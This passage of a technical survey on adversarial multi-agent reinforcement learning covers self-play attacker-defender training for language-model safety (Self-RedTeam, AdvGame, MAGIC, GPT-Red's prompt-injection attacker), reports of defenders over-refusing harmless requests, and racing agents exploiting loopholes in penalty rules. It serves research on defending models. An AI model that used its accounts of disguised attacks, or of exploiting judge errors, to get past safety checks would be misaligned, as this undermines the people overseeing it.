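The full method gained at least half of the possible benefit from adapting and lost little or no robustness. Without the pool, the agent adapted slightly better but became easier to exploit than one that had trained directly against the rival. Training the model to win mattered only for the ant.

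These figures probably overstate the method's performance somewhat, because Shen and How chose the weights of the three terms using results against the same two rivals as in the final scores. Robustness here also refers only to performance against a single learning opponent.

### When an adversary can spoil the game

All these methods either rely on the game being zero-sum or treat the contest between adversary and victim as zero-sum. In cooperative games, this leads to what *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* calls self-sabotage. An adversary ruins the victim's score by ruining its own, as the adversary that collected no coins did.

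Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The second player can also quit, which gives both players −1. An adversary in the second player's role will always quit. The victim then gets −1 whatever it does, so training against this adversary teaches the victim nothing.

The researchers therefore require the adversary to be rational: its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that a partner could play. This rules out quitting, which is never a best response, but still lets the adversary go right against a victim that always goes left, because going right is a best response to a partner that goes right. The victim can improve by choosing each side half the time, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against any rational partner. In a zero-sum game, the requirement changes nothing, because hurting the victim as much as possible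 is already a best response to the victim's policy.

Rational policy gradient enforces this requirement with an extra agent called a manipulator:

1. The adversary plays a separate copy of the game with the manipulator as its partner, and learns only to maximise its own reward there.
2. The adversary then plays with the victim, and the algorithm records how badly the victim does.
3. The algorithm adjusts the manipulator so that the adversary's next round of learning will lower the victim's score further.

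In step 3, the algorithm calculates how a change in the manipulator's behaviour would change what the adversary learns. The adversary learns to play well with a partner whose habits clash with the victim's. It never receives a reward for hurting the victim. It also practises a little with the victim, so that the two don't fail just because they have never played together.

The researchers tested this in Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by serving soup. In a small kitchen, a victim trained by self-play scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself, but 4.6 when paired with a rational adversary that moved around the kitchen in the opposite direction.

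They also used the method to train cooks. An existing approach aims to produce different styles by training pairs of cooks to score well within each pair and badly across pairs. In the small kitchen, cooks from different pairs scored only 1.25 together, because they blocked the plates to stop each other from serving. With manipulators, cooks from different pairs scored 240. The researchers conclude that this kitchen allows hardly any truly incompatible styles. But their own adversary, which was supposed to be rational, had reduced a victim to 4.6 in the same kitchen. The new cooks may instead have learned to adapt, since their training included some practice with each other.

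Tests with unfamiliar partners support that explanation. The researchers paired cooks from separate training runs and had each pair play 1,000 games. In one kitchen, self-play cooks could not work together at all when they came from two groups that differed only in how strongly training encouraged random moves. The cooks trained with manipulators did well there with almost any partner. In two kitchens that were more complicated, they scored much higher with one another than self-play cooks did, and rarely scored close to zero.

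A test in the coin-collecting game again shows why one attack is not enough to judge an agent's robustness. The researchers attacked victims with two kinds of rational adversary. One tried to minimise the victim's score, and the other tried to maximise how far that score fell below what another agent would have scored in the victim's place. A self-play victim scored 0.96 against the first kind but only 0.16 against the second. A victim trained against the second kind scored 0.85 and 0.84 respectively. Victims given the sort of cooperative training that worked so well in Overcooked scored 0.96 and 0.25, little better than self-play.

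Adding manipulators made training the pairs of cooks about three times slower. There is also no proof that the adversaries the method trains are rational.

### Worst-case strength and ordinary strength

Making an agent harder to exploit often makes it weaker in ordinary play, but it doesn't have to make it weaker against strong opponents. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average against every opponent. The hardened KataGo lost most of its games to the network it had started from, but this loss of strength was not an unavoidable result of robustness, and more training or a larger network might have reversed it.

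PATROL improved both kinds of strength. Guo and colleagues tested its policies and those from self-play against ready-made agents that neither had trained with. The table shows the ready-made agents' win rates for each side they played.

| Contest | Against PATROL | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 13%, 32% | 28%, 38% |
| Kick and Defend | 12%, 30% | 52%, 50% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 14%, 21% | 26%, 52% |
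| Sumo, ants | 24%, 21% | 25%, 22% |

The self-play policies were probably far enough from equilibrium that better training could improve both at once.

A near-equilibrium policy inevitably wins less from weak opponents than it could, but how much less varies from game to game. In Leduc poker, the policy that Timbers and colleagues tested won only 30% of what it could have won from a weak opponent. In the bluffing game Liar's Dice, the same kind of policy won 87%.

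*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* tests a similar choice in sumo. The researchers trained victims to withstand different attack budgets, then attacked each victim at every one of those budgets. The table gives the adversary's score, counting a draw as half a win.

| Victim's training | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.7 | Attack budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Defence for budget 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
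| Defence for budget 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Defence for budget 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Each defence worked best against the budget it was meant for, as in the Rush and Feint example. The victim lost 0.06 by preparing for full control when the adversary had a budget of only 0.3, and 0.21 by preparing for 0.3 when the adversary had full control. A designer who doesn't know how much control an adversary will have would therefore lose less here by preparing for too much than for too little.

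## Language models trained as attacker and defender

Language models also face opponents, such as users who reword a harmful request until the model stops refusing it. Since 2025, several groups have turned this contest into a training game. An attacker model writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, a defender model replies, and a reward model scores the exchange.

In Markov game terms, the state is the conversation so far, an action is a complete message, and the transition adds that message to the conversation. In the simplest version, the attacker sends one prompt, the defender gives one answer, and the judge's verdict determines both payoffs. The defender reads the prompt before answering, so it doesn't need to randomise as the defender in Rush and Feint did.

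### Why train both sides at once

Developers usually collect successful attacks on a finished model and then train the model to resist them. *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025) argues that this approach keeps finding the same few exploits. An attacker trained against a frozen model gains nothing by finding a second weakness once it has found one that works. If the defender is learning too, an attack soon stops earning reward and the attacker has to find another.

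Jaques is a co-author of Self-RedTeam, a method that Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, published in June 2025 and later revised. A single model plays both roles under different instructions:

1. As attacker, it receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. A harmful request should become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should look suspicious.
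2. As defender, it sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. In both roles, the model reasons privately before it writes.
3. The judge, a model called WildGuard, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

The defender gains h for a harmless answer and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses f for doing the opposite. The attacker's payoff from the exchange is the negative of the defender's.

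The f term discourages the defender from refusing every prompt. A defender that did so would score perfectly on the h term alone, because it would never give a harmful answer. With the f term, refusing a harmless prompt earns only h − f, while a helpful answer earns h + f. The attacker receives a separate reward for preserving the intent of the original request, so that the defender practises on both harmful and harmless prompts.

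Some defences do make models refuse harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tested a rival method, LLM-LAT, on Llama 3.1 8B. It almost eliminated harmful answers, but it also cut the model's compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest from 92.4% to 0.4%. These requests sound dangerous but are innocent, such as asking how to kill a process on a computer.

### Self-RedTeam's results

The first version of the paper reported that self-play produced attacks that were 21.8% more diverse than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender, using a measure that compares the meanings of attacks in pairs. In the final version, the self-play attacks stayed diverse throughout training, while those from the attacker trained against a fixed defender became steadily less diverse. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender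 used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. The middle column is a fairer baseline than the original model, because it shows the same model after reinforcement learning against a fixed set of attacks.

| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
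| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmful answers, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Win rate in general chat, AlpacaEval 2 | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

The first three rows use disguised harmful requests. Training for both trained versions also included ordinary conversations. Without those conversations, self-play reduced harmful answers on WildJailbreak further, to 27.2%, but the win rate in general chat fell to 21.0%.

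In the talk, Jaques cites reductions of up to 95% in harmful answers. In the final paper, reductions of that size occur only on undisguised requests, most of which the standard models already refused. On one test of such requests, for example, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, the reductions ranged from 38% to 76% across five models.

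### The equilibrium argument

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about the game, which rests on four premises:

1. The game is zero-sum.
2. Training reaches a Nash equilibrium.
3. The judge is right about which answers are harmful.
4. The defender always has a safe answer available, because it can refuse.

At equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. In the proof, an unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores at least 0. Suppose the equilibrium defender answers some prompt unsafely. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium payoff must be −1. But the defender could then do better by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

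The proof works if the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the best answer to prompt A is a refusal, which scores 0. On prompt B, the defender gives an excellent safe answer worth 0.5 nine times in ten and a harmful one worth −1 one time in ten, for an average of 0.35. The attacker always sends A, because 0 is worse for the defender than 0.35. The harmful answers to B therefore don't lower the defender's score, and the pair is in equilibrium even though the defender would sometimes answer B harmfully.

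A defender that refuses both prompts is also in equilibrium with this attacker, so equilibrium doesn't ensure that the defender is useful. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They prove that every answer such a defender might give is safe. Such an equilibrium is harder to reach in training, because the defender practises only on the prompts it receives.

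### Testing the premises

The game is zero-sum when the players are limited to certain policies. The payoffs for harm and refusal cancel out, but two other rewards do not. Both players earn a reward for separating their private reasoning from their message, and the attacker earns one for preserving the intent of the request. Liu and colleagues treat these rules as constraints on which policies are allowed. Allowed attackers follow the format and can still write harmless prompts, and allowed defenders follow the format and do not refuse harmless prompts.

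Nobody can impose such limits exactly on a neural network, so training penalises violations instead. The penalised game matches the constrained one exactly only as the penalty weight grows without bound, but Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough weight keeps the error small.

They also say the theorem applies unchanged to the constrained game, but this conflicts with the fourth premise. The proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the constraints forbid. One repair is to drop the ban on refusing harmless prompts, since the f term already discourages such refusals. The proof then works if f is smaller than h, because a refusal always scores at least h − f, which is positive, and a harmful answer scores at most f − h, which is negative.

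**Training reaches an equilibrium.** Liu and colleagues say their theorem describes an equilibrium and is "not a guarantee of convergence to one". The defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100% during training, but they note that this measures its success only against the attacker it trained with. Other attacks still worked on the 7B model. PAIR, which rewords a request after each refusal, succeeded 18.5% of the time, down from 30.5% before training. X-Teaming, which plans a conversation over several turns, succeeded 80% of the time, down from 88%. These attacks should have failed if all four premises had held.

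The theorem assumes the judge is right, since it counts an answer as safe if the judge does. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 0.24. Answers altered to deceive the judge fooled some judges every time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges also become less reliable when they assess jailbreak attacks or answers from unfamiliar models. These errors matter because training rewards the defender for any harmful answer that the judge passes.

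To check whether the defender was only exploiting its judge's errors, Liu and colleagues trained another defender with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. It did better than the WildGuard-trained defender on 8 of 11 safety measures, so the improvement did not come only from exploiting one judge. The two judges may still make some of the same errors. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge along with the attacker and defender, using labels decided by majority vote.

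### Meta's non-zero-sum game

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (December 2025), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta proposed AdvGame, a version that drops the zero-sum payoff. They argue that the zero-sum form makes the attacker's task too easy, because an attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The defender then learns little about recognising harmful requests.

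AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for misleading the defender into complying when the original request is harmful or declining when it is harmless. The attacker can't achieve either result with gibberish.

The attacker and defender are also separate models, because Paulus and colleagues think a model that can write harmful attacks is unsafe to use as a defender. The judge compares two answers and picks the better one, which language models do more reliably than scoring a single answer. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely. To keep training stable, the prompts and answers come from a version of each model whose weights are a running average of its recent weights.

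Each side also receives a penalty for moving away from its starting model. Paulus and colleagues show that the game then has a unique equilibrium if policies can store a separate probability for every response. But this equilibrium does not guarantee safety, because the penalty leaves some probability on every response the starting model could give.

The table gives the percentage of disguised harmful requests that drew a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B.

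| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker not trained to win | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame, judge scores answers singly | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame, no averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| AdvGame with conventional reinforcement learning | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

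AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam, but the table doesn't show that the new payoffs were the reason. The version in the last row is the closest to Self-RedTeam, but it differs in both its payoffs and its use of separate models. Its advantage is much smaller than the full method's, so the paired comparisons and the averaging probably contributed a lot. Training the attacker to win made less difference than either.

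The Qwen defender remained useful. It answered 94.4% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in WildJailbreak, compared with 100% for the original model, and its score on the general benchmark Arena-Hard rose from 55.5 to 61.3. The Llama 3.1 8B defender answered 69.9% of these prompts, down from 98.8% for the original model, so some of its safety came from refusing too much.

### Later versions and new attackers

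Paulus and colleagues also ran attacks that adapt to each defender. PAIR succeeded on 45.0% of requests against the original Qwen model, 37.2% against the model trained with Self-RedTeam and 7.2% against the one trained with AdvGame. GCG, which searches for strings of characters that need not be readable, succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's training attacker writes only natural language, so its defender never trained against unreadable strings.

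Wen and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam's released 7B model in multi-turn conversations. At least one of ten attack strategies worked for 89.9% of harmful requests, compared with 94.9% for the original model. Individual attacks succeeded about half the time against both. With their own method, MAGIC, at least one strategy worked for 85.4% of requests, and 43.0% of individual attacks succeeded.

MAGIC alternates between training an attacker model and training a separate defender model. One comparison suggests that the main benefit of training the attacker may be that the defender refuses fewer harmless requests. A defender trained against a frozen attacker gave harmful answers to 12.7% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 19.8% for the defender from full MAGIC. But it answered only 81.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest, while the full MAGIC defender answered 94.5%.

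Training both sides does not always keep attacks diverse. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found that their attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests. They suggest this may explain why their best defender failed on 24.0% of DAN's prompts, compared with 4.7% of HarmBench's. Because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, the defender dominated unless they first trained the attacker alone. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) addresses forgetting by training the model again on its past failures, much as a policy pool brings back old opponents.

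Whether a defender seems to refuse too much depends on the test. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reduced a combined measure of harmful answers by 43.2% across five attack methods that its defender had not trained on. The defender refused none of 100 ordinary harmless prompts, but it often refused harmless requests involving fiction or role-play. Its MT-Bench score for general conversation also fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

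The largest experiment so far is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which used about as much computation to train an attacker as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

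In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test on nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's flaws. In a separate self-play run, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every saved version of the defender, so the attacker was not just cycling through the same strategies.

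OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against the new model. In tests using attacks and tasks kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Wallace and colleagues say robustness "remains far from solved".

GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks during these tests, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. KataGo's defences stopped familiar adversaries but failed against newly trained ones, so a stricter test would continue GPT-Red's training against the finished GPT-5.6. Comparing defences across laboratories is even harder because, as *ACEA* (2026) points out, the co-training methods provide no common arena for testing any attacker against any defender.

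## Penalties and violation budgets

Training against opponents reinforces any behavior that wins, which in a race can include ramming a rival off the road. Designers who want to prevent this add a safety constraint, which limits what the agent may do or cause. Penalties, violation budgets and ending the episode early discourage violations, but the agent can still commit them.

### Penalties and budgets

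The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Let c(s, a) be a cost that equals 1 when an action causes a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent then trains on

r(s, a) − λ c(s, a),

where λ is the amount of reward it should be willing to give up to avoid one collision. This number is hard to choose, because a designer is more likely to know how many collisions are tolerable than how many seconds of lap time each one is worth.

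A violation budget sets the tolerable number directly. The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function and a limit d to the ordinary decision process:

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d.

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit this model to Eitan Altman, who showed that a finite problem of this kind has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, though it may need to randomise. The budget limits the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still incur a very high cost in an occasional game.

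The Rush and Feint game shows how a penalty and a budget differ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that rushing causes a collision in 20% of games against a defender who holds and in 50% against one who lunges, while feinting never causes one. The attacker trains against a defender who always holds, with a budget of one collision in ten games. It can therefore rush half the time. This wins 45% of games, compared with 60% if it always rushed.

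No fixed penalty reliably produces this half-and-half mixture of rushing and feinting. With a penalty of λ per collision, rushing is worth 0.6 − 0.2λ and feinting is worth 0.3. The attacker always rushes if λ is below 1.5 and always feints if it is above. At exactly 1.5 the two are equally good, so every mixture of them has the same expected reward.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

The Lagrangian method searches for the right penalty while the agent trains. It combines the reward and the budget in one expression,

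L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d),

and alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy for the current λ, and the algorithm then updates the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_c(π) − d)),

where α is a step size. The penalty rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the final λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. A high price means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to stay within the budget.

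In the example, the penalty starts at 0 and the attacker always rushes, which puts it over budget. The penalty climbs until it passes 1.5, when the attacker switches to feinting, and then falls until the attacker rushes again. In the long run the attacker rushes in about half the rounds, so its average behaviour meets the budget, but each policy either collides twice as often as allowed or never rushes. As in fictitious play, an engineer who deploys the latest policy may not get the properties of the average. Neural networks change more gradually, but the penalty and the policy can still oscillate in response to each other.

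Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every policy within the budget, not just the average. From recent games, it estimates how a small change to the policy would affect the reward and the expected cost. It then chooses the change with the highest estimated reward that satisfies two conditions:

- J_c(current policy) + estimated change in J_c ≤ d
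- the new policy's action probabilities stay close to the current ones

The second condition matters because the estimates are accurate only for small changes. If the policy is already over budget and no small change would fix this, the algorithm uses the step to reduce the cost. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one exact step can overshoot the budget. The bound assumes that the environment stays the same, but in a competitive game the opponent may have changed since the games used for the estimates were played.

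### Ending the episode

Many designers end the episode at the first violation. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this as a way to model constraints that must hold at every step, with a violation sending the agent to a failure state it can never leave.

If an episode ends when an agent crashes, the agent's incentive to avoid crashing depends on the reward it expects from continuing. An agent that expects 5 more points would lose them by crashing. But if the agent loses 0.01 points per step to encourage speed, and expects 200 more steps without a win, crashing now would spare it a loss of 2 points, so it has a reason to crash. Designers can prevent this by adding a crash penalty larger than any loss the agent could avoid this way.

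In a game with a winner, the designer can instead count a violation as a loss. The touchdown game does this when a robot falls or causes a collision. However, a player who is about to lose anyway then has no reason to be cautious. Adding a separate penalty would preserve some reason for caution, but the game would no longer be zero-sum.

People take more risks when they are behind, too. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced trained drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss drone racing champion. Schaepper finished all ten solo runs, but in five one-on-one races he completed on average 53% of the distance before crashing, while the trained drone completed all five. He said that falling behind early pushes pilots into riskier lines. Geles and colleagues conclude that their drones keep the same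 safety margins whether they are leading or trailing. But the drones finished ahead of Schaepper in nearly every race, so the races provide little evidence of how they fly when losing to a person.

### Budgets and new opponents

In a competitive game, the expected cost depends on both the agent's policy π and the opponent's policy π′, so it should be written J_c(π, π′). Training controls this cost only for the opponents the agent meets during training.

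The attacker that rushes half the time collides in 10% of games against the defender it trained with, but in 25% against a new defender that always lunges. Its win rate also rises, from 45% to 50%, so a designer who tracked only the results would miss the increase in collisions.

Geles and colleagues observed the same failure in simulated drone races. Their drones received a penalty for flying within 20 centimetres of a rival and a larger one for hitting it, and nine out of ten collisions also ended the episode. In one version, four drones with separate networks learned together and almost never collided, because each had settled on a different line through the gates. But the policies had learned to avoid only their three training partners, so when each raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the distance on average.

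Training against varied opponents helped. Geles and colleagues trained another policy mostly against its own past versions, but drew a quarter of its opponents from a pool of 20 other policies, some of which ignored their rivals. In races against copies of itself, the policy completed about 90% of the distance with four drones, the number it had trained with, and 56% with eight. Its crash rate averaged 23% over all field sizes, compared with 78% for policies that had trained alone and could not observe their rivals.

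Geles and colleagues used a reward that penalised collisions and close approaches, and raising the weight on these penalties made the drones slower and safer. Their statement that the policies learned to behave safely "without explicit safety constraints" therefore overstates the role of competition. The experiment shows that the choice of opponents determines how well such penalties work, but it does not show that the penalties are unnecessary.

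A stricter budget would have to hold against every possible opponent. In the example, the attacker could then rush only 20% of the time, which would lower its win rate against a holding defender to 36%. In a real race, an agent may be unable to meet this requirement, since a rival can drive into it whatever it does. The designer then has to decide who is at fault in each collision.

### Exploiting an agent's fear of penalties

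Suppose the attacker incurs a penalty of 1 per collision. Against the ordinary holding defender, rushing is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the attacker rushes. Now suppose the defender holds so recklessly that 40% of rushes end in a collision, but the attacker still wins as often. Rushing is then worth only 0.2, so an attacker who recognises this defender feints instead, and its win rate falls from 60% to 30%. The defender gains even if it incurs the same penalty per collision, because no collisions happen when the attacker feints.

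Giving the penalty to the other player as a bonus would keep the game zero-sum, but it would reward a player for getting hit.

Players can exploit penalties even when a rule does assign fault. In *Fair Play in the Fast Lane*, Huang, Hao and colleagues (2025) simulated a motor-racing rule that lets the leading driver move across only once to block a pursuer. A planning program chose both cars' moves. The defender's score was based on distance, minus 15 points for breaking the rule. The attacker's top speed was 12 metres per second and the defender's was 10. The table shows the attacker's average lead after six seconds from 50 starting positions. Negative numbers mean that it was still behind.

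| Who takes the rule into account | Straight | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| Neither driver | −2.10 m | −1.96 m |
| Attacker only | −2.10 m | −1.96 m |
| Defender only | −2.10 m | −1.96 m |
| Both drivers | +4.27 m | +2.50 m |

When both drivers took the rule into account, the attacker drew the defender into blocking one side and then passed on the other, where a second block would have broken the rule. When only the defender took the rule into account, the attacker expected to be blocked again and stayed behind. The penalty therefore hurt the defender only against a rival who knew about it, and tests against other rivals would not have revealed the weakness.

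This is the outcome the rule is meant to produce, since the faster car should be able to pass. The same tactic does more harm when the penalty covers events that the rival can cause, such as any collision regardless of fault.

### GT Sophy and the cost of caution

Sony's racing agent GT Sophy is the best-documented case of designers trying to get such penalties right. It drives in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation racing game in which human stewards decide which driver is to blame for a collision. Their rules are imprecise and depend on context. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that the agent received data on when cars touched, but not on whether a steward would have penalised anyone.

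The agent was too cautious even before the designers tuned the collision penalties. Its main reward was for progress along the track. When the car ahead was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, because following earned almost as much reward as passing and was less risky. Wurman and colleagues added a reward proportional to the distance the agent gained on nearby cars, and an equal penalty when those cars gained on it.

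The first versions of the racing agent to compete against expert drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, received a penalty for every collision, whoever caused it. According to Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), these versions sometimes braked unnecessarily near other cars or gave way when one approached. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove on alone.

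Pulling over was the right choice under that reward, though not under the rules of racing. The agent could not control other drivers, so staying away from them was the only reliable way to avoid collisions. The team also worried that opponents would learn to exploit this aversion and force the agent off the road.

### Loopholes in the rules about fault

The team next tried to penalise only collisions that the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples of stewards' decisions to train a model to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand, based on those examples and on conversations with stewards.

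Every version of the rules had loopholes, and the agents found ways to hit other cars without triggering the penalty. Just over a week before their first public race, in July 2021, the agents were pushing opponents out of the way and blocking too aggressively. Polyphony Digital's drivers warned that stewards would disqualify the agents.

More precise rules could have closed some of these loopholes, but training searches for whatever the rules miss, much as an adversarial policy searches for a victim's weaknesses. A penalty for every collision has no such gaps because it does not depend on fault, but a large penalty makes agents timid.

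The final reward combined a small penalty of this kind with heavier ones for clear fault. Wurman and colleagues define three terms and tuned their weights by hand for each track:

- **Any collision:** −1 if the agent's car touches any other car.
- **Rear-end collision:** −Σ c_i f_i ‖v − v_i‖², where c_i is 1 if the agent touches car i, f_i is 1 if car i is in front, and v and v_i are the two cars' velocities.
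- **Unsporting collision:** −1 if the agent hits a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or is in a collision on a bend that was not caused by another car running into the back of it.

The rear-end term is proportional to the square of the difference in velocity, so hitting a car while closing at 10 metres per second brings 25 times the penalty of doing so at 2. The team used the unsporting term only on the fastest track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, where raising the penalty for any collision had made the agent very timid.

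The team had about a week to train and select new agents. In July, four copies of GT Sophy lost to four of the world's best players by 70 points to 86. GT Sophy received two collision infractions and a warning, while the players received one infraction. After further changes, it won the October rematch 104–52, driving assertively and mostly cleanly, though no more cleanly than the human players. On the Sarthe track, where most of that day's incidents happened, GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, and the players received one penalty and two warnings.

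Wurman and colleagues also trained agents without some of the collision penalties. Removing the penalty for any collision made the agents more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged their driving much too unsporting.

The improvement came only partly from the mixture of penalties. The earliest agents were timid when penalized for any collision, but the final agent raced hard even with such a penalty. Sony AI credits better driving near other cars and better training opponents. An agent that can drive safely beside a rival has less reason to avoid one, so the right size for a penalty depends on the agent's skill.

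### The choice of training opponents

Self-play alone did not prepare GT Sophy to race against people. An agent that has raced only against copies of itself will run into the back of a human driver who brakes a fraction of a second earlier than it would, and it will be blamed for the collision. Wurman and colleagues contrast this with Go and chess, where one player's mistake does not get the other player penalised.

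The researchers therefore compared three groups of training opponents by training five agents from scratch against each group. Every agent then drove ten seven-lap races on the Sarthe track, in teams of four against four copies of the October GT Sophy. They recorded the average team score, where 19.5 was a tie, and the number of questionable collisions.

Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers got middling scores and caused many collisions, because the built-in drivers behaved too similarly. Agents trained against accident-prone policies kept away from other cars and were not competitive. Agents trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved policies from earlier experiments scored highest and caused the fewest collisions.

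Sony AI describes the behaviour of the agents trained against aggressive drivers as "learned helplessness". The reward is enough to explain it. Near an aggressive driver, a collision is likely whatever the agent does, and the agent is penalised for it either way, so the best response is to keep its distance. The agents then kept their distance from polite drivers too, where it was unnecessary. The very large penalties had a similar effect, which makes sense because the expected penalty for driving near a rival is the size of the penalty times the chance of a collision, so raising either one increases it.

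However, the test favoured the mixture, because all the opponents were well-behaved copies of an agent that had trained against it. The groups might have ranked differently in a race against reckless, unfamiliar opponents.

People also did much of the final selection. Automated tests first narrowed thousands of saved policies using measures such as lap times and collisions. A committee then reviewed the remaining candidates' test results and videos, and Polyphony Digital's drivers raced against the finalists. At Sarthe the team used a separate, more careful policy for the first 2,100 metres, though one car still collided with a human player at the first chicane. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that human expertise had gone into the reward, the opponents and the choice of the final policy. Human selection weakens the claim that the agent learned etiquette from its reward,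 because the committee could discard policies that had failed to learn it.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) automated much of this process for the newer Gran Turismo 7. GPT-4o writes several reward functions from a description of the goal, and the system trains an agent with each of the most promising. GPT-4.1 then compares videos and driving data from the agents and picks the best one, and a person comments on it before the next round. The method produced agents competitive with GT Sophy on the one combination of car and track they tested. It replaces the committee with a model that judges behaviour, so an agent could still be selected despite bad habits that the model fails to detect.

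### What is proved for zero-sum games with a budget

GT Sophy's designers found their penalties by trial and error. For a restricted class of games, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a Lagrangian method works. Two players compete for a zero-sum reward while sharing one budget:

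expected cost of player 1 + expected cost of player 2 ≤ b.

In a constrained Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its policy alone unless the change breaks the budget. The algorithm uses one penalty λ for both players and raises it when their combined cost is too high. It estimates the unknown transition probabilities from past games.

The theorem bounds two totals over T games. One is the amount by which the players' combined cost exceeds the budget. The other is regret, which adds up what each player loses by not playing its equilibrium policy against an opponent who does. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, both are at most of order

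(|X| + |Y|) L √(T(|A| + |B|)),

where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of states for the two players, |A| and |B| are their numbers of actions, and L is the length of a game. Since the totals grow only with √T, the bound on the average per game shrinks to a tenth when the players play 100 times as many games.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Each player has its own state, which the other player's actions cannot affect.
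- Each player's cost depends only on its own state and action, and varies randomly around a fixed average. The reward may change arbitrarily from game to game.
- Some pair of policies stays strictly below the budget.
- Both players run the algorithm.

These assumptions suit two competitors who draw on a shared energy supply, but they don't hold for collisions. Whether two cars collide depends on both cars' positions, and the impact changes how both move.

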